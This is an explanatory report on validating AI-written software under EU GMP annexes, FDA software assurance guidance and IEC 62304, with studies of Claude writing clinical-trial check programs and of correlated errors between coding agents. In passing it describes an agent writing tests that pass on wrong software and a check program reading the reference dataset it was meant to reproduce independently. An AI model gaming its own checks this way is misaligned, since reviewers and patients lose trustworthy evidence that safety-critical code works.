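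A model that ranks code for human review is also difficult to classify under the draft rules. If it sends half of the functions to an engineer and clears the rest, it determines which critical code nobody reads. A static classifier might meet the conditions in Annex 22, including a baseline for how many defects current reviewers catch. A language model would be harder to justify in this role than in writing code, because its mistakes would let defective code skip human review, which is one of the checks that make the impact of AI-written code indirect.

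### Code and tests under the revised Annex 11

For a function that falls under Annex 11, the European Commission's 2025 draft revision emphasizes requirements and tests. It omits the 2011 version's formal quality assessment at every life-cycle stage, and no clause mentions reviewing source code. A company would have to decide from its own risk assessment and procedures how closely people should read code written by an AI agent.

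The draft ties the extent of validation to the risk of each requirement, so the effort can vary within a single function. For the temperature function, the rule for adding up repeated excursions could get exhaustive tests and a line-by-line reading, while the colour of the on-screen warning could get a quick look. Clause 2.3 also allows alternatives to the listed practices if the company has proved and documented that they give at least the same level of control. A company might try to justify automated code review under this clause, but it would first need to know how well its human reviewers perform.

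The draft is less flexible about tests, which must follow approved plans and scripts detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests correctly. A test counts towards validation only if it traces back to a requirement or specification. An agent can write 500 tests for the temperature function in a few minutes, but they don't count as evidence until someone has linked them to requirements and approved the scripts. The draft encourages the use of tools to maintain these links, so software could do much of the clerical work.

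The revision would also cover changes in more detail. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* calls the current annex "rather modest" on the subject because it requires only that companies make changes in a controlled manner under a defined procedure. Under the revision, a significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity should lead to renewed qualification and validation. Periodic reviews should also consider the combined effect of several changes, which would be useful when a coding agent makes thirty small edits a month that each look harmless.

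The draft's clauses on audit trails, the automatic records of who changed what and when, give the clearest support for selective human review. The draft states that reviewing every entry "may not be effective" and calls for reviews targeted by risk. Someone not directly involved in the work should carry them out, normally before batch release. The clauses show that European inspectors accept selective review when the company can explain its selection, but they cover changes to data and settings, so they don't authorise anyone to skip reviewing code.

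### What the Qualified Person certifies

A Qualified Person who certifies a batch confirms that it was made and checked as the law and its marketing authorisation require. When batches are certified in a computerised system, the Annex 11 now in force allows only Qualified Persons to certify them and requires an electronic signature. An AI system could assemble the evidence for a batch of vaccine, but a person would still have to certify it.

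The revised Annex 11 mentions the Qualified Person only twice. It includes them among the people who should cooperate closely on computerised systems, and it states that they should have access at batch release to any audit trail review that directly affects the product. For example, such a review might show that, the day before release, someone raised the permitted time outside the temperature range from 30 to 45 minutes, and why.

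Neither draft requires the Qualified Person to read code. If the temperature function has a defect, they may certify dozens of batches in good faith before anyone notices. Certification makes someone answerable for each batch, but it is a weak safeguard against software errors. A company that reduces code review should not rely on it to catch errors that reviewers might have found.

The duty has become more explicit for veterinary medicines. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that directly applicable EU regulations have covered Qualified Person certification and controls on computerised systems since 16 July 2026, and that they use "shall" where the older guidance used "should". The draft annexes discussed here still use "should".

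### The objections and the EMA workshop

Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). The revision of Annex 11 drew about 2,900, according to a conference talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy that Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*. Cuddy said one of the main objections to Annex 22 was that guidance should not categorically prohibit particular technologies. Many respondents wanted regulators to consider how critical the application is, what the model is for, and what controls and oversight the company has.

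IFPMA called the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and worries that PIC/S members outside the EU may adopt it. It would rather extend existing rules on risk management, and argues that manufacturing is relatively safe for AI because its data are mostly neither personal nor medical. That is a reasonable point about privacy, but it has little bearing on the risk of a model approving spoiled vaccine for release.

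Drapeau has a better argument against relying so heavily on determinism. Drug makers already validate biological assays that vary from run to run, and they have always depended on people, who vary even more. They manage this by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. But he also explains why lifting the ban would not be enough to allow language models. The draft requires test data that played no part in training, and a company can't show this if the model was trained on a huge collection of text that the company can't inspect. The draft also requires control over changes, but the vendor of a hosted model may alter it without notice. If regulators relaxed these clauses too, they would probably have to require more of the human reviewer, along the lines of clauses 3.3 and 10.5.

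At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked EMA and national regulators to allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were still listening and had no position on the request. They also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, describes an open day for experts and a closed day on which the drafting group would review their contributions. The workshop's main subject was guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain bad output. EMA asked what form of human oversight is still necessary once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions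 for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would suffice. None of the published questions concerned AI that writes software.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) set aside 35 minutes for human oversight and accountability, plus 20 for questions. The speakers listed for all six topics came from industry or professional associations, although EMA had also invited academics and regulators. Drapeau doubts that regulators would spend two days on guardrails if they did not intend to reconsider the ban, but he presents this as his own interpretation. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the experts' answers and the drafting group's conclusions are not public.

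The annex is also running late. In February, EMA expected to publish it by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) aimed to give the Commission final texts of both annexes in the last quarter of 2026, and scheduled an inspectors' meeting for 25 and 26 November. But EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027. On 4 November, Bhandari described it as still a consultation draft, and no final version appears to have followed.

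The draft revision of Annex 11 relies on Annex 15 for its general principles of validation, and GMP Publishing reports that EMA has moved the final revision of Annex 15 to April 2028. Companies may therefore have to apply a new Annex 11 alongside an old Annex 15 for a year or more. For now they work under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which has no rule on generative AI.

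## FDA guidance on matching software testing to risk

The draft revision of Annex 11 ties validation to the risk of each requirement, but a company still has to work out how much testing a particular function needs. FDA has published a method for this, called computer software assurance, with worked examples. It is a risk-based way to establish and maintain confidence that software is fit for its intended use. FDA says the burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

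FDA issued the current version of the guidance on 3 February 2026. It replaced a September 2025 version, partly to match new quality rules for medical devices that had taken effect the day before. The guidance covers software that device makers use to manufacture devices or run their quality systems, but not software that is itself a device or part of one, such as the program that controls an infusion pump.

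The guidance also excludes drug manufacturing. FDA's device and biologics centres prepared it and only consulted the drug centre. The biologics centre also regulates vaccines, but the guidance applies only to the devices that centre oversees. A vaccine maker can therefore use the method but must still satisfy the drug rules.

Drug companies are still interested in the guidance. Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA's CSA Guidance Is Final* (2026) describes it as a fundamental change in how manufacturers validate production software. However, drug companies need to do some adapting to use it, because its method differs from ICH Q9, the international guideline on quality risk management that they already follow. ICH Q9 combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas FDA's method starts from any reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one. According to RAPS, commenters on the draft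 liked the risk-based approach but asked FDA to stay closer to ICH Q9.

### From intended use to the test record

The manufacturer first identifies what each part of the software is for. Software has a direct role if it automates production, inspection or a quality process, or if it maintains a required quality record. It has a supporting role if, for example, it tests other software or handles general record-keeping. Manufacturers must validate both kinds, though supporting software often needs less work. The requirement does not cover email and accounting programs.

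One program can have several uses. In FDA's example, a spreadsheet that only records the time and temperature of a curing process may need no more than a vendor assessment, installation and configuration. If someone adds a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the formula may need further validation.

In the guidance's only sentence on AI, FDA states that the method can apply to "artificial intelligence/machine learning tools" that a company uses in production or its quality system. A model that inspects pump housings for cracks clearly qualifies. The guidance doesn't discuss AI that writes code, and its two closest examples suggest different answers about whether such a tool qualifies.

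The first is a tool that turns a user's actions on screen into automated tests. FDA classes "development tools that test or monitor software systems" as supporting software, and it rates this one as low risk because it runs in a separate test environment, where a failure would only disrupt or delay updates. The second is a debugger that programmers use while writing a quality system. FDA places the debugger outside the quality rules because it is not part of the finished system and programmers remove everything it added before release.

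A coding agent resembles the debugger, except that the code it adds stays in the system, so the company must validate that code whatever it decides about the agent. An agent that writes tests resembles the first tool but can fail in a worse way, by writing tests that pass when the software is wrong. If the company relies on those tests as evidence that a safety-related function works, FDA's reason for the low rating no longer holds.

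After determining the intended use, the manufacturer rates the risk. FDA calls the process risk high if a failure "may result in a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety". It classes all other process risks as not high, although manufacturers may use finer grades. A power cut counts as foreseeable even at a site that rarely has one.

As with the vaccine function, the rating depends on whether a person checks the result. FDA gives the example of a feature that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch any mix-up, and the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the software also does the checking, the rating rises to high.

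The risk rating depends on what would happen if the function failed, not on who wrote the code. AI authorship therefore doesn't raise the rating, and an agent's excellent record doesn't lower it.

The rating then guides the choice of tests. In scripted testing, someone records the test cases in advance, and a person or a tool executes them. A robust version has step-by-step procedures and expected results for every case, while a limited version scripts some cases and leaves the rest open. In unscripted testing, nobody prescribes the tester's actions. FDA describes three forms:

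- **Scenario testing** follows sequences of interactions between the software and its users or other systems.
- **Error guessing** uses the tester's knowledge of past failures to try to break the software.
- **Exploratory testing** sets broad objectives and lets the tester design each test in response to the last one.

FDA suggests considering scripted or mixed testing for high-risk functions and unscripted testing for the others, but allows the reverse when it works better. Coding agents may make scripted testing of lower-risk functions more common. Unscripted testing is appealing partly because it saves people days of writing scripts, but an agent can write them in minutes. People still have to approve the scripts.

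Error guessing is also harder with AI-generated code. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that such code fails differently from human code, often because it is syntactically correct but does the wrong thing. Testers whose instincts come from experience with human mistakes may look in the wrong places.

Manufacturers can reduce testing further if other controls would catch a failure. These include later inspection of the product, monitoring of the software in use, and work the software vendor has already done.

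Finally, the manufacturer records the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems and their resolution, a conclusion, and who did the testing and when. FDA's list includes review and approval only "when appropriate". FDA prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots, which would spare device makers the click-by-click documentation that Fakhouri criticised.

A test record can be short. FDA's sample, for a spreadsheet that graphs data on defective products, takes up about a page. The tester checks that users can create, read, update and delete an analysis. When someone types text into a numeric field, an error appears at once, so the company adds a rule that accepts only numbers and repeats the test.

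For AI-written code, it would make sense to also record which parts of a change AI helped to write and what task description the AI received, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends. A later investigator could then see whether a defect came from the task description or from how the AI interpreted it.

### A nonconformance system written by an AI agent

The guidance's appendix works through a system for managing nonconformances, which are cases where a product fails to meet its requirements. The manufacturer in the example buys the software and configures it. FDA rates three of its functions separately:

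| Function | Rating and reason | Testing | Record of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation: opens a record, collects the necessary data and assigns an owner | Not high, because staff separate and label the affected product anyway | Exploratory | Summary of what the tester tried, with objectives passed or failed |
| Electronic signature: captures who signed, when and in what role | Not high, because a failure could breach the rules but should not endanger anyone | Scenarios with users | Testing performed and any issues |
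| Product containment: asks whether product that has left the company's control needs correction or removal | High, because without the prompt unsafe product could stay in use | Detailed scripts, including repeated runs | Full protocol, a result for each case, and an authorised person's signature |

If an infusion pump maker has an AI agent write this system instead of buying it, the ratings stay the same, but the company loses a large part of its evidence. In FDA's example, the manufacturer relies for all three functions on its assessment of the vendor's software development practices, quality system and cybersecurity documents. The company that sells the agent may have certificates, but it did not develop this system, so the pump maker has no such vendor to assess.

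The pump maker therefore has to produce the requirements, design, code review and traceability itself, as it would if its own engineers had written the code. The 2002 guidance still applies to this development evidence, and in it FDA warns that testing alone is usually not enough to establish that software is fit for use. The 2026 guidance does not list reading source code among its testing activities, so a company that followed only the table above would release agent-written code that nobody had read.

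In a hypothetical example with three functions, scripted testing takes 30 hours per function and unscripted testing takes 5. Scripted testing of all three would take 90 hours. If FDA's ratings call for scripted testing of only one, the total falls to 40. Reading and tracing the agent's code at 10 hours per function raises it to 70. The company still saves 20 hours, but 30 of the 50 hours saved on testing go to work that a vendor would otherwise have done.

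**Initiation** needs the least testing. A tester could try to submit a report with no lot number, assign a report to someone who has left the company, or have two people report the same fault at once. The tester then writes a short summary of the results. The process owner still has to decide what data a report must contain. Someone should also confirm that staff separate and label defective pumps without waiting for the software, because the low rating depends on it.

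The electronic signature function deserves more attention than its rating suggests. Other customers have usually used the signature function in a purchased system, but this one is new and untried. Scenario testing with users would show whether the record contains the right name and time, but it would probably not reveal that the agent had left a maintenance account that can sign without a password. An engineer should read this code closely, or the company could use an established signature component and have the agent write only the connection to it. The quality unit decides which records need a signature and what each signature means.

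**Product containment** takes most of the testing effort. The scripts should cover pumps in hospitals, pumps in the warehouse, a lot split between the two, a lot whose location is unknown, and pumps that leave the building after someone opens the report. A person who understands recalls must approve the expected result for each case. Even when the function works perfectly, it only prompts a person to decide whether to recall the pumps.

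The agent could write these scripts too, but preferably not in the session in which it wrote the function. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, using three small services with 46 planted faults. Tests by the agent that had built each service caught 85.1% of the faults. A second agent, running the same model but without the builder's conversation, wrote tests from the specification, added more after seeing the code, and caught 95.4%. A verifier from another provider did no better than the builder, possibly because it was a weaker tester.

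The builder's programs were all correct, so the experiment can't show how well either set of tests would catch the faults that agents actually introduce. But the builder often handled a subtle case correctly and never tested it, so a later change could have broken that case without failing any of the builder's tests. This is a particular concern for a validated system, where the same tests may have to check years of changes.

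In nine out of ten runs, the second agent, verifying from the specification, raised at least one open question about it for people to answer. For the pump maker, one might be whether a pump on loan to a hospital is still under the company's control, which only the company can answer. The agent's independent tests would also have blocked 8 of 15 correct releases, even after Sion and April accounted for a defect in their own test software. Sion and April leave the release decision to a person, who needs to see which tests failed and why.

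### Software inside the pump

If the same agent writes the code that controls the pump's infusion rate, that code is part of a device and FDA's 2026 guidance does not apply. The usual standard is IEC 62304, which covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software and sorts that software into three safety classes. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* defines Class A as software that cannot cause injury and Class B as software that could cause non-serious injury. Class C is software that could cause death or serious injury, so a program that could deliver a fatal dose is Class C unless something outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, prevents the harm.

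The class determines what the manufacturer has to do. All software needs configuration management and a process for resolving problems. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), only Class C software needs a documented detailed design, and it has the heaviest testing and verification requirements. The manufacturer can choose its methods, but it can't replace the required activities with brief exploratory testing, as it might for the initiation form.

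When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, notes that many manufacturers misunderstand this rule, which serves only to determine the class. Under it, a pump maker cannot move the infusion code from Class C to Class B by showing that its agent rarely makes mistakes. The manufacturer can take barriers outside the software into account, as in FDA's process ratings.

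FDA recognises the current edition of IEC 62304, which dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The working group received almost 1,500 comments on the first committee draft of a new edition and decided to prepare a second draft. Johner Institute now expects publication perhaps in 2029. Some commentators had expected the new edition this year; *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (Mannion, 2025), for example, gave a proposed date of August 2026.

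The draft would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour and put Classes B and C together in the higher one. Mannion warns that this would add many requirements for software now in Class B. This could change, since members of the German standards committee have discussed letting manufacturers keep something like the distinction between B and C within the higher level.

The new edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to settle how to treat coding agents. IntuitionLabs reports that the edition's material on AI is in an annex with no mandatory requirements. That annex covers health software that contains AI. The draft scope, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, excludes the validation of tools used to design devices. It also excludes software for quality systems, so the standard would still not cover the nonconformance system.

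### Critical thinking in the GAMP guides

GAMP, a series of industry guides from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), is a counterpart to FDA's method that fits drug makers more closely. FDA refers device makers to the main guide, GAMP 5, for further testing and validation methods. The 2025 GAMP guide on AI builds on GAMP 5, according to Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*. It has no legal force, but it was written for GxP work, whereas FDA's method applies to drug makers only by analogy.

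ISPE says the AI guide promotes scaling life-cycle activities to risk and using critical thinking. In GAMP, critical thinking means that people who understand the process decide what evidence a system needs, instead of completing every template for every system. For the vaccine maker's temperature function, they might skip a separate test of the screen layout and spend the time testing what happens when a sensor stops reporting.

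The AI guide covers systems that contain AI, so GAMP 5 is probably the better fit for an ordinary function that an agent wrote. The advice on critical thinking applies to both, but it is easy to appear to follow it without doing so. An agent can draft a risk assessment that uses the right terms and rates the initiation form as low risk because "containment procedures are in place". That rating depends on whether the night shift follows the procedures, which only someone who knows the factory can tell.

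### When the risk rating is wrong

Rating a function's risk too low can remove scrutiny that the function needs. The nonconformance system shows how this could happen. Its containment function might get the pumps' location from the initiation form, which the agent could have written to enter "warehouse" whenever the user leaves the location blank. If a nurse reports a faulty pump and a clerk leaves that field empty, the system would never prompt anyone to consider whether pumps in hospitals need to be returned.

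The scripted tests of the containment function could all pass, because each would supply a correct location. The fault is in the initiation form, which is rated low-risk because staff separate and label defective product. Staff can't do that for a pump that is already in a hospital, so the low rating is wrong for shipped pumps.

The guidance has several safeguards against this. Companies following it should consider foreseeable failures, including data integrity problems and user mistakes, and a blank field is easy to foresee. The low rating still leads to some testing, and an exploratory tester who left the location empty might notice what the form did. The company must also keep a record of the reasoning behind the rating, so a colleague could see that it leaves out shipped pumps. Monitoring after release might find the fault, but by then the system could have missed a recall.

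These safeguards mostly depend on someone rechecking the work, and a low risk rating makes that less likely. FDA lists independent review of the test plan only for scripted testing, and only "when appropriate". In the nonconformance example, only the high-risk function needs an authorised person's signature. If an analyst wrongly rates the initiation form as low risk, the guidance does not clearly require anyone else to check the rating.

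A wrong risk rating can also keep FDA from learning of a change in advance. For devices with premarket approval, which include many of the riskiest, a manufacturer should give FDA 30 days' notice of a production software change that could foreseeably compromise safety. Other changes may go into a periodic report, usually annual. The manufacturer uses the same risk analysis to decide which applies, so one mistake could reduce both its own testing and FDA's chance to object.

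Rating each function separately is riskier when an agent writes the whole system. An agent asked to tidy up the code may move a calculation from the containment function into the initiation form, and the old ratings would then no longer match the code. The analysis FDA expects after every change should therefore also cover the ratings, and any function that supplies data to a high-risk function should get the stricter tests for that data.

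Having a second person review low risk ratings would take little time. Suppose a company has 100 functions, 20 of which could endanger patients, and it wrongly rates two of those 20 as low risk, so they get unscripted instead of scripted testing. Suppose also that one function in ten has a serious defect, and that scripted testing finds 90% of such defects while unscripted testing finds 60%. The two errors would raise the average number of defects missed in the 20 dangerous functions from 0.2 to 0.26, an increase of 30%. Using the earlier figures of 30 hours per function for scripted testing and 5 for unscripted, the 82 low ratings save 2,050 hours. Spending half an hour challenging each low rating would take 41 hours, about 2% of the time saved. The reviewer should know where the pumps are used and should not be the engineer who directed the agent.

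## AI-written check programs for clinical trials at Merck

FDA's device guidance lets manufacturers test low-risk software lightly, but companies that run clinical trials have mostly checked their analysis programs by the most expensive method available, double programming. Two programmers write the same analysis separately from one specification and compare the results. The production program supplies the numbers for the trial report, and the check program is used only to check them.

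Suppose a sponsor, the company responsible for a trial, is testing an Alzheimer's drug and wants each patient's change in cognitive score at week 8. Patients don't all come in on day 56, so the specification defines a window of days around each planned visit. One programmer turns those rules into code, usually in the statistical language SAS, and a second does the same without looking at the first program. If one program assigns a day 70 visit to week 8 and the other assigns it to week 12, the outputs differ, and the programmers check the specification to see which is right.

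*Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization* explains why double programming took hold. Finnemeyer and Phares wrote the paper for a working group of PHUSE, an industry association for people who program and analyse clinical data. Programmers generally consider double programming better than reading code. Most analysis programs serve a single study and keep changing as its data arrive, so sponsors haven't thought it worthwhile to put each one through full software validation. Two matching outputs are also easy to show to an inspector.

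The method takes two people's time, and the second person is often less independent than intended. Check programmers usually compare their work with the production output as they go. At worst, they adjust their own program until it reproduces that output, errors included. Both programmers also work from the same specification, so they can misread a passage in the same way and still produce matching outputs.

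### What the trial rules require

Double programming is customary, but the main standard for clinical trials leaves the method of quality control to the sponsor. That standard is ICH E6(R3), the 2025 guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation. Under section 3.16.2, which Finnemeyer and Phares reproduce, the sponsor should ensure "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis".

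The same section calls for an analysis plan, unless the trial protocol already gives enough detail, and for rules set in advance on which participants to include in each analysis. The sponsor should be able to trace how it derived each value from the collected data, and should keep records of its programs and the checks on them. Section 3.11.3 adds that quality control of data handling should be risk-based.

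E6(R3) refers sponsors to a companion guideline, ICH E9, for the statistical principles behind trial design, analysis and reporting. FDA and EMA both rely on ICH guidance for the validation of statistical analyses. Of the documents the working group reviewed, a guide from the MHRA, the UK regulator, comes closest to recommending double programming. It suggests it as one technique alongside peer review.

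A sponsor could therefore give the second programmer's job to an AI without breaking an explicit rule, but it would have to defend the result as appropriate quality control. An AI set-up reused across trials would probably also count as a computerised system. Under Section 4.3.4, sponsors should validate such systems before use and validate later changes according to their risk. A new version of the underlying model would presumably count as such a change.

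### Claude as the second programmer

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, propose using Anthropic's Claude to write the check programs. Both work at Merck & Co. in New Jersey, but the views in the paper are their own, and it is not evidence that Merck relies on the method in regulatory submissions. They cite an estimate that checking takes 30–50% of all programming effort.

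In their design, one instance of Claude writes the production program and another writes the check program. The second instance receives only the specification and the collected trial data. Separate sessions and credentials keep it away from the first instance's code, logs and conversation, and an audit log records what goes into and comes out of the models. Three mechanisms then shape the check program:

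- **Trace tree:** a plan that Claude has to produce before it writes code. For every variable, the plan gives the relevant passage of the specification, the logic, the special cases, anything ambiguous and a way to verify the result.
- **Decision router:** a set of rules that assigns each dataset to full AI generation, AI generation with enhanced human review, or manual programming. It looks at the quality of the specification, the type of dataset, and the number of complex variables and ambiguities.
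- **Agent skills:** prompt templates for each type of dataset, which contain standard coding patterns and checks.

Before Claude writes any code, a programmer reads the trace tree, corrects the plan where necessary and settles any ambiguities in the specification. In the test data, for example, the specification didn't say whether a patient with a dosing record but no date belonged in the safety analysis. If a specification is too poor to work from, it goes back to its author. Qualified programmers must also review the finished code before anyone uses it in a submission.

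### What the test measured

Yan and Zhang tried the framework on CDISCPilot01, a public example submission based on an Alzheimer's trial. It covered 254 patients and five datasets with 51,294 records in total. Claude wrote about 850 lines of Python, and the researchers compared its output with validated datasets from the same package.

| Dataset | Records | Router's choice | Average match | Weakest variable |
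|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics | 254 | Enhanced human review | 99.6% | Baseline weight, 93.7% |
| Adverse events | 1,191 | Full AI generation | 99.9% | Event began during treatment, 99.5% |
| Time to event | 254 | Full AI generation | 100% | None |
| Blood chemistry | 37,132 | Full AI generation | 99.2% | Low, normal or high result, 96.2% |
| Cognitive scores | 12,463 | Full AI generation | 97.1% | Analysis visit, 90.9% |

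Claude's output exactly matched the reference data on 43 of the 54 variables compared. The average disagreement per dataset ranged from zero to 2.9%, but the rate for a single variable can be much higher. Claude assigned about 1,130 of the 12,463 cognitive scores (about 9%) to a different visit from the reference data. These scores measure whether the drug works, so errors in them are especially serious. The output still passed all 13 automatic logic checks. One of them confirmed that each change in score equalled the current score minus the baseline, which can be true even if the visit is in the wrong week.

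The router, a form of triage, ranked the datasets badly. It assigned patient characteristics to enhanced review, although Claude did well on them, and assigned the cognitive scores, on which Claude did worst, to full AI generation. It had counted only two complex variables and two ambiguities in the cognitive dataset. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the router's thresholds need recalibrating.

They also attribute the remaining mismatches to ambiguities that the trace trees had flagged beforehand, but their own results seem inconsistent with this. The tree for blood chemistry flagged no ambiguities, yet 3.8% of the values classifying results as low, normal or high differed, apparently because of a harmless difference in coding. They explain the mismatches in the cognitive scores by saying that the specification defined visit windows differently from their initial interpretation, which sounds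 more like a misreading than an ambiguity. A person had spent about ten minutes reviewing that dataset's plan and did not catch it.

Reading the plan first may be part of the problem. A second human programmer starts with the specification and has to decide what week 8 means. A trace tree reviewer sees Claude's interpretation before forming one, and a plausible interpretation is easy to accept. A sponsor could have the reviewer write down the visit windows and other difficult rules before opening the tree. This would take longer, but it would restore some of the independence that double programming is meant to provide.

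The process took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review. Refining a few ambiguous variables took another 10 to 15 minutes. Yan and Zhang compare this with 3–5 programmer-days for manual checking, but people who know the data estimated that figure, and nobody timed a programmer doing the same work. The 46 minutes also covered only the trace trees and their ambiguities. Somebody would still have to go through the 207 findings from an automated code checker, many of which were trivial or false. In their conclusion, Yan and Zhang give a more cautious figure of about one day for the AI-assisted process.

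The separation of two AI programmers was only a proposal. No second instance of Claude wrote a production program, and the barrier between instances was not in effect. One check program read the reference dataset to work out how to group small trial sites, because the specification didn't give the threshold. The code checker caught this, but a match on that variable doesn't show whether Claude could have derived it independently. The test data are also public, so Claude may have seen them or programs written for them during training.

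The match rates therefore measure how often Claude's check program agreed with a good answer, not how many errors it would catch in a bad production program. A sponsor could test that by planting mistakes in the production code, such as a visit window one day too short.

### Whether two AI programs make the same mistakes

Suppose two programs each get 2% of values wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04% of values (0.02 × 0.02), or four in a dataset of 10,000. Comparing the outputs could still reveal some of those four errors, because the two wrong values might differ.

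Now suppose that half of each program's errors come from a misreading that both share. Both are then wrong on at least 1% of values, or about 100 in the same dataset, and the wrong values match. The number of hidden errors has risen 25-fold although neither program has become less accurate. Cases where one program is right and the other wrong would fall from about 3.9% of values with independent errors to about 2%, and a sponsor could easily mistake this drop in mismatches for higher quality.

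Yan and Zhang warn that two instances of Claude will tend to misinterpret a specification in the same way because they have identical weights, so they describe the human programmer as the genuinely independent reviewer. They didn't measure how often these shared misinterpretations occur, but others have done so for code outside clinical trials.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 students independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together more often than chance would predict. The researchers gave the original specification to coding agents from several vendors, which ran 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed an initial screen of 200 tests, and the researchers ran each one on a million random inputs.

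Most of the programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many contained the same geometry mistake. The specification required yes-or-no answers about the smallest circle that contains three points, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. When this mistake makes two programs answer wrongly, they give the same answer, so comparing them would show a match.

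Using a different vendor's agent made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent product (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different products (87 of 158).

Copies of one model seem more likely to share errors than different models are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to about 72% for edge cases. When three programs voted on each answer, groups from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that fully independent errors would have allowed, while mixed groups achieved 44%.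 Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving two copies of Claude different instructions is unlikely to make their errors independent.

The models in that study were mostly small or old by late 2026, and newer models make fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether their remaining mistakes overlap less. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on multiple-choice questions were more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Repeating a request may not help either. In *VerilogMonkey* (2025), a study of code for hardware design, one model gave exactly the same wrong program on every attempt at one problem, in a test that allowed 512 attempts.

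In the experiment with planted faults described earlier, however, a fresh session of the same model wrote better tests than the session that had built the software, so separation does remove some blind spots. A second program can also be useful even if it shares some errors with the first. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The 1986 experiment showed that human programmers' errors are not independent either. A sponsor needs to know whether two copies of Claude share more errors than two of its own programmers, and none of these studies measured that on trial data.

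It would be safer for a person to write the production program and Claude to write the check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises research in which language models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were spread widely, so a person and a model should make the same mistake less often than two copies of a model. If only a tenth of the errors in the 2% example were shared, both programs would be wrong on about 0.23% of values instead of 1%. The sponsor would save the work of one programmer instead of two. This arrangement is also closer to what Yan and Zhang tested, since they compared Claude's output with data that did not come from a second Claude.

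The check program would have to recalculate the results, as in double programming, rather than just run AI-written tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests tend to target the mistakes that models make and often miss human ones. A full recalculation doesn't depend on guessing what mistakes the other programmer made.

### Steps that needed an expert

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on real patient data in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The data came from a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The model worked on the data in 27 separate runs, 18 of which included the statistical analysis. It ran in three modes, from ordinary chat to a largely autonomous agent.

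In nine runs, Claude received definitions of the outcomes and wrote its own analysis plan. The first analysis should have included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the runs included only 5,794. In the six runs in the two less autonomous modes, Wu and colleagues traced the missing 184 eyes to the same mistake, a cut-off that excluded values exactly at the limit.

These nine runs can also serve as a rough test of double programming by copies of one model. They form 36 pairs. In 14 pairs, the two runs disagree about the number of eyes, so a person would investigate. In one pair, both runs are right, and in the other 21, both give the same wrong number. A sponsor that trusted agreement would therefore accept a wrong number in 21 of the 22 pairs that agree.

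A detailed specification fixed most of these problems. When Claude received a full analysis plan, seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes. But Claude included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In four of the eight runs, the estimated effect of a patient's initial vision was 1.22 to 1.26 instead of about 1.43. Three of the four wrong values round to 1.26, so those three would have matched if compared to two decimal places.

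Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert has to verify three things before anyone reports the results:

- the formula of the statistical model, compared line by line with the plan;
- the rules that decide which patients are in the analysis;
- the concordance, which measures how well the model predicts who reaches an outcome sooner.

In one run, the code produced a concordance of 0.87 instead of 0.75 because it had split patients' follow-up into far too many intervals. This made the model look better, and nothing in the output showed the error.

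The published analysis itself did not adjust for patients who contributed two eyes, and some of its variables violated an assumption of the model. Claude repeated the omission and tested the assumption only when asked, running the relevant diagnostics in 17 of 18 runs. Output that matches a reference perfectly can therefore repeat the reference's mistakes, a limitation that also applies to Merck's match rates.

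Wu and colleagues argue that checking the code line by line cancels out much of the time saved, and call this a "verification time-tax". They don't measure it in hours, so it can't be compared with Yan and Zhang's 46 minutes. Even if they did, the two figures would cover different work, since reading a plan is much quicker than auditing the resulting code.

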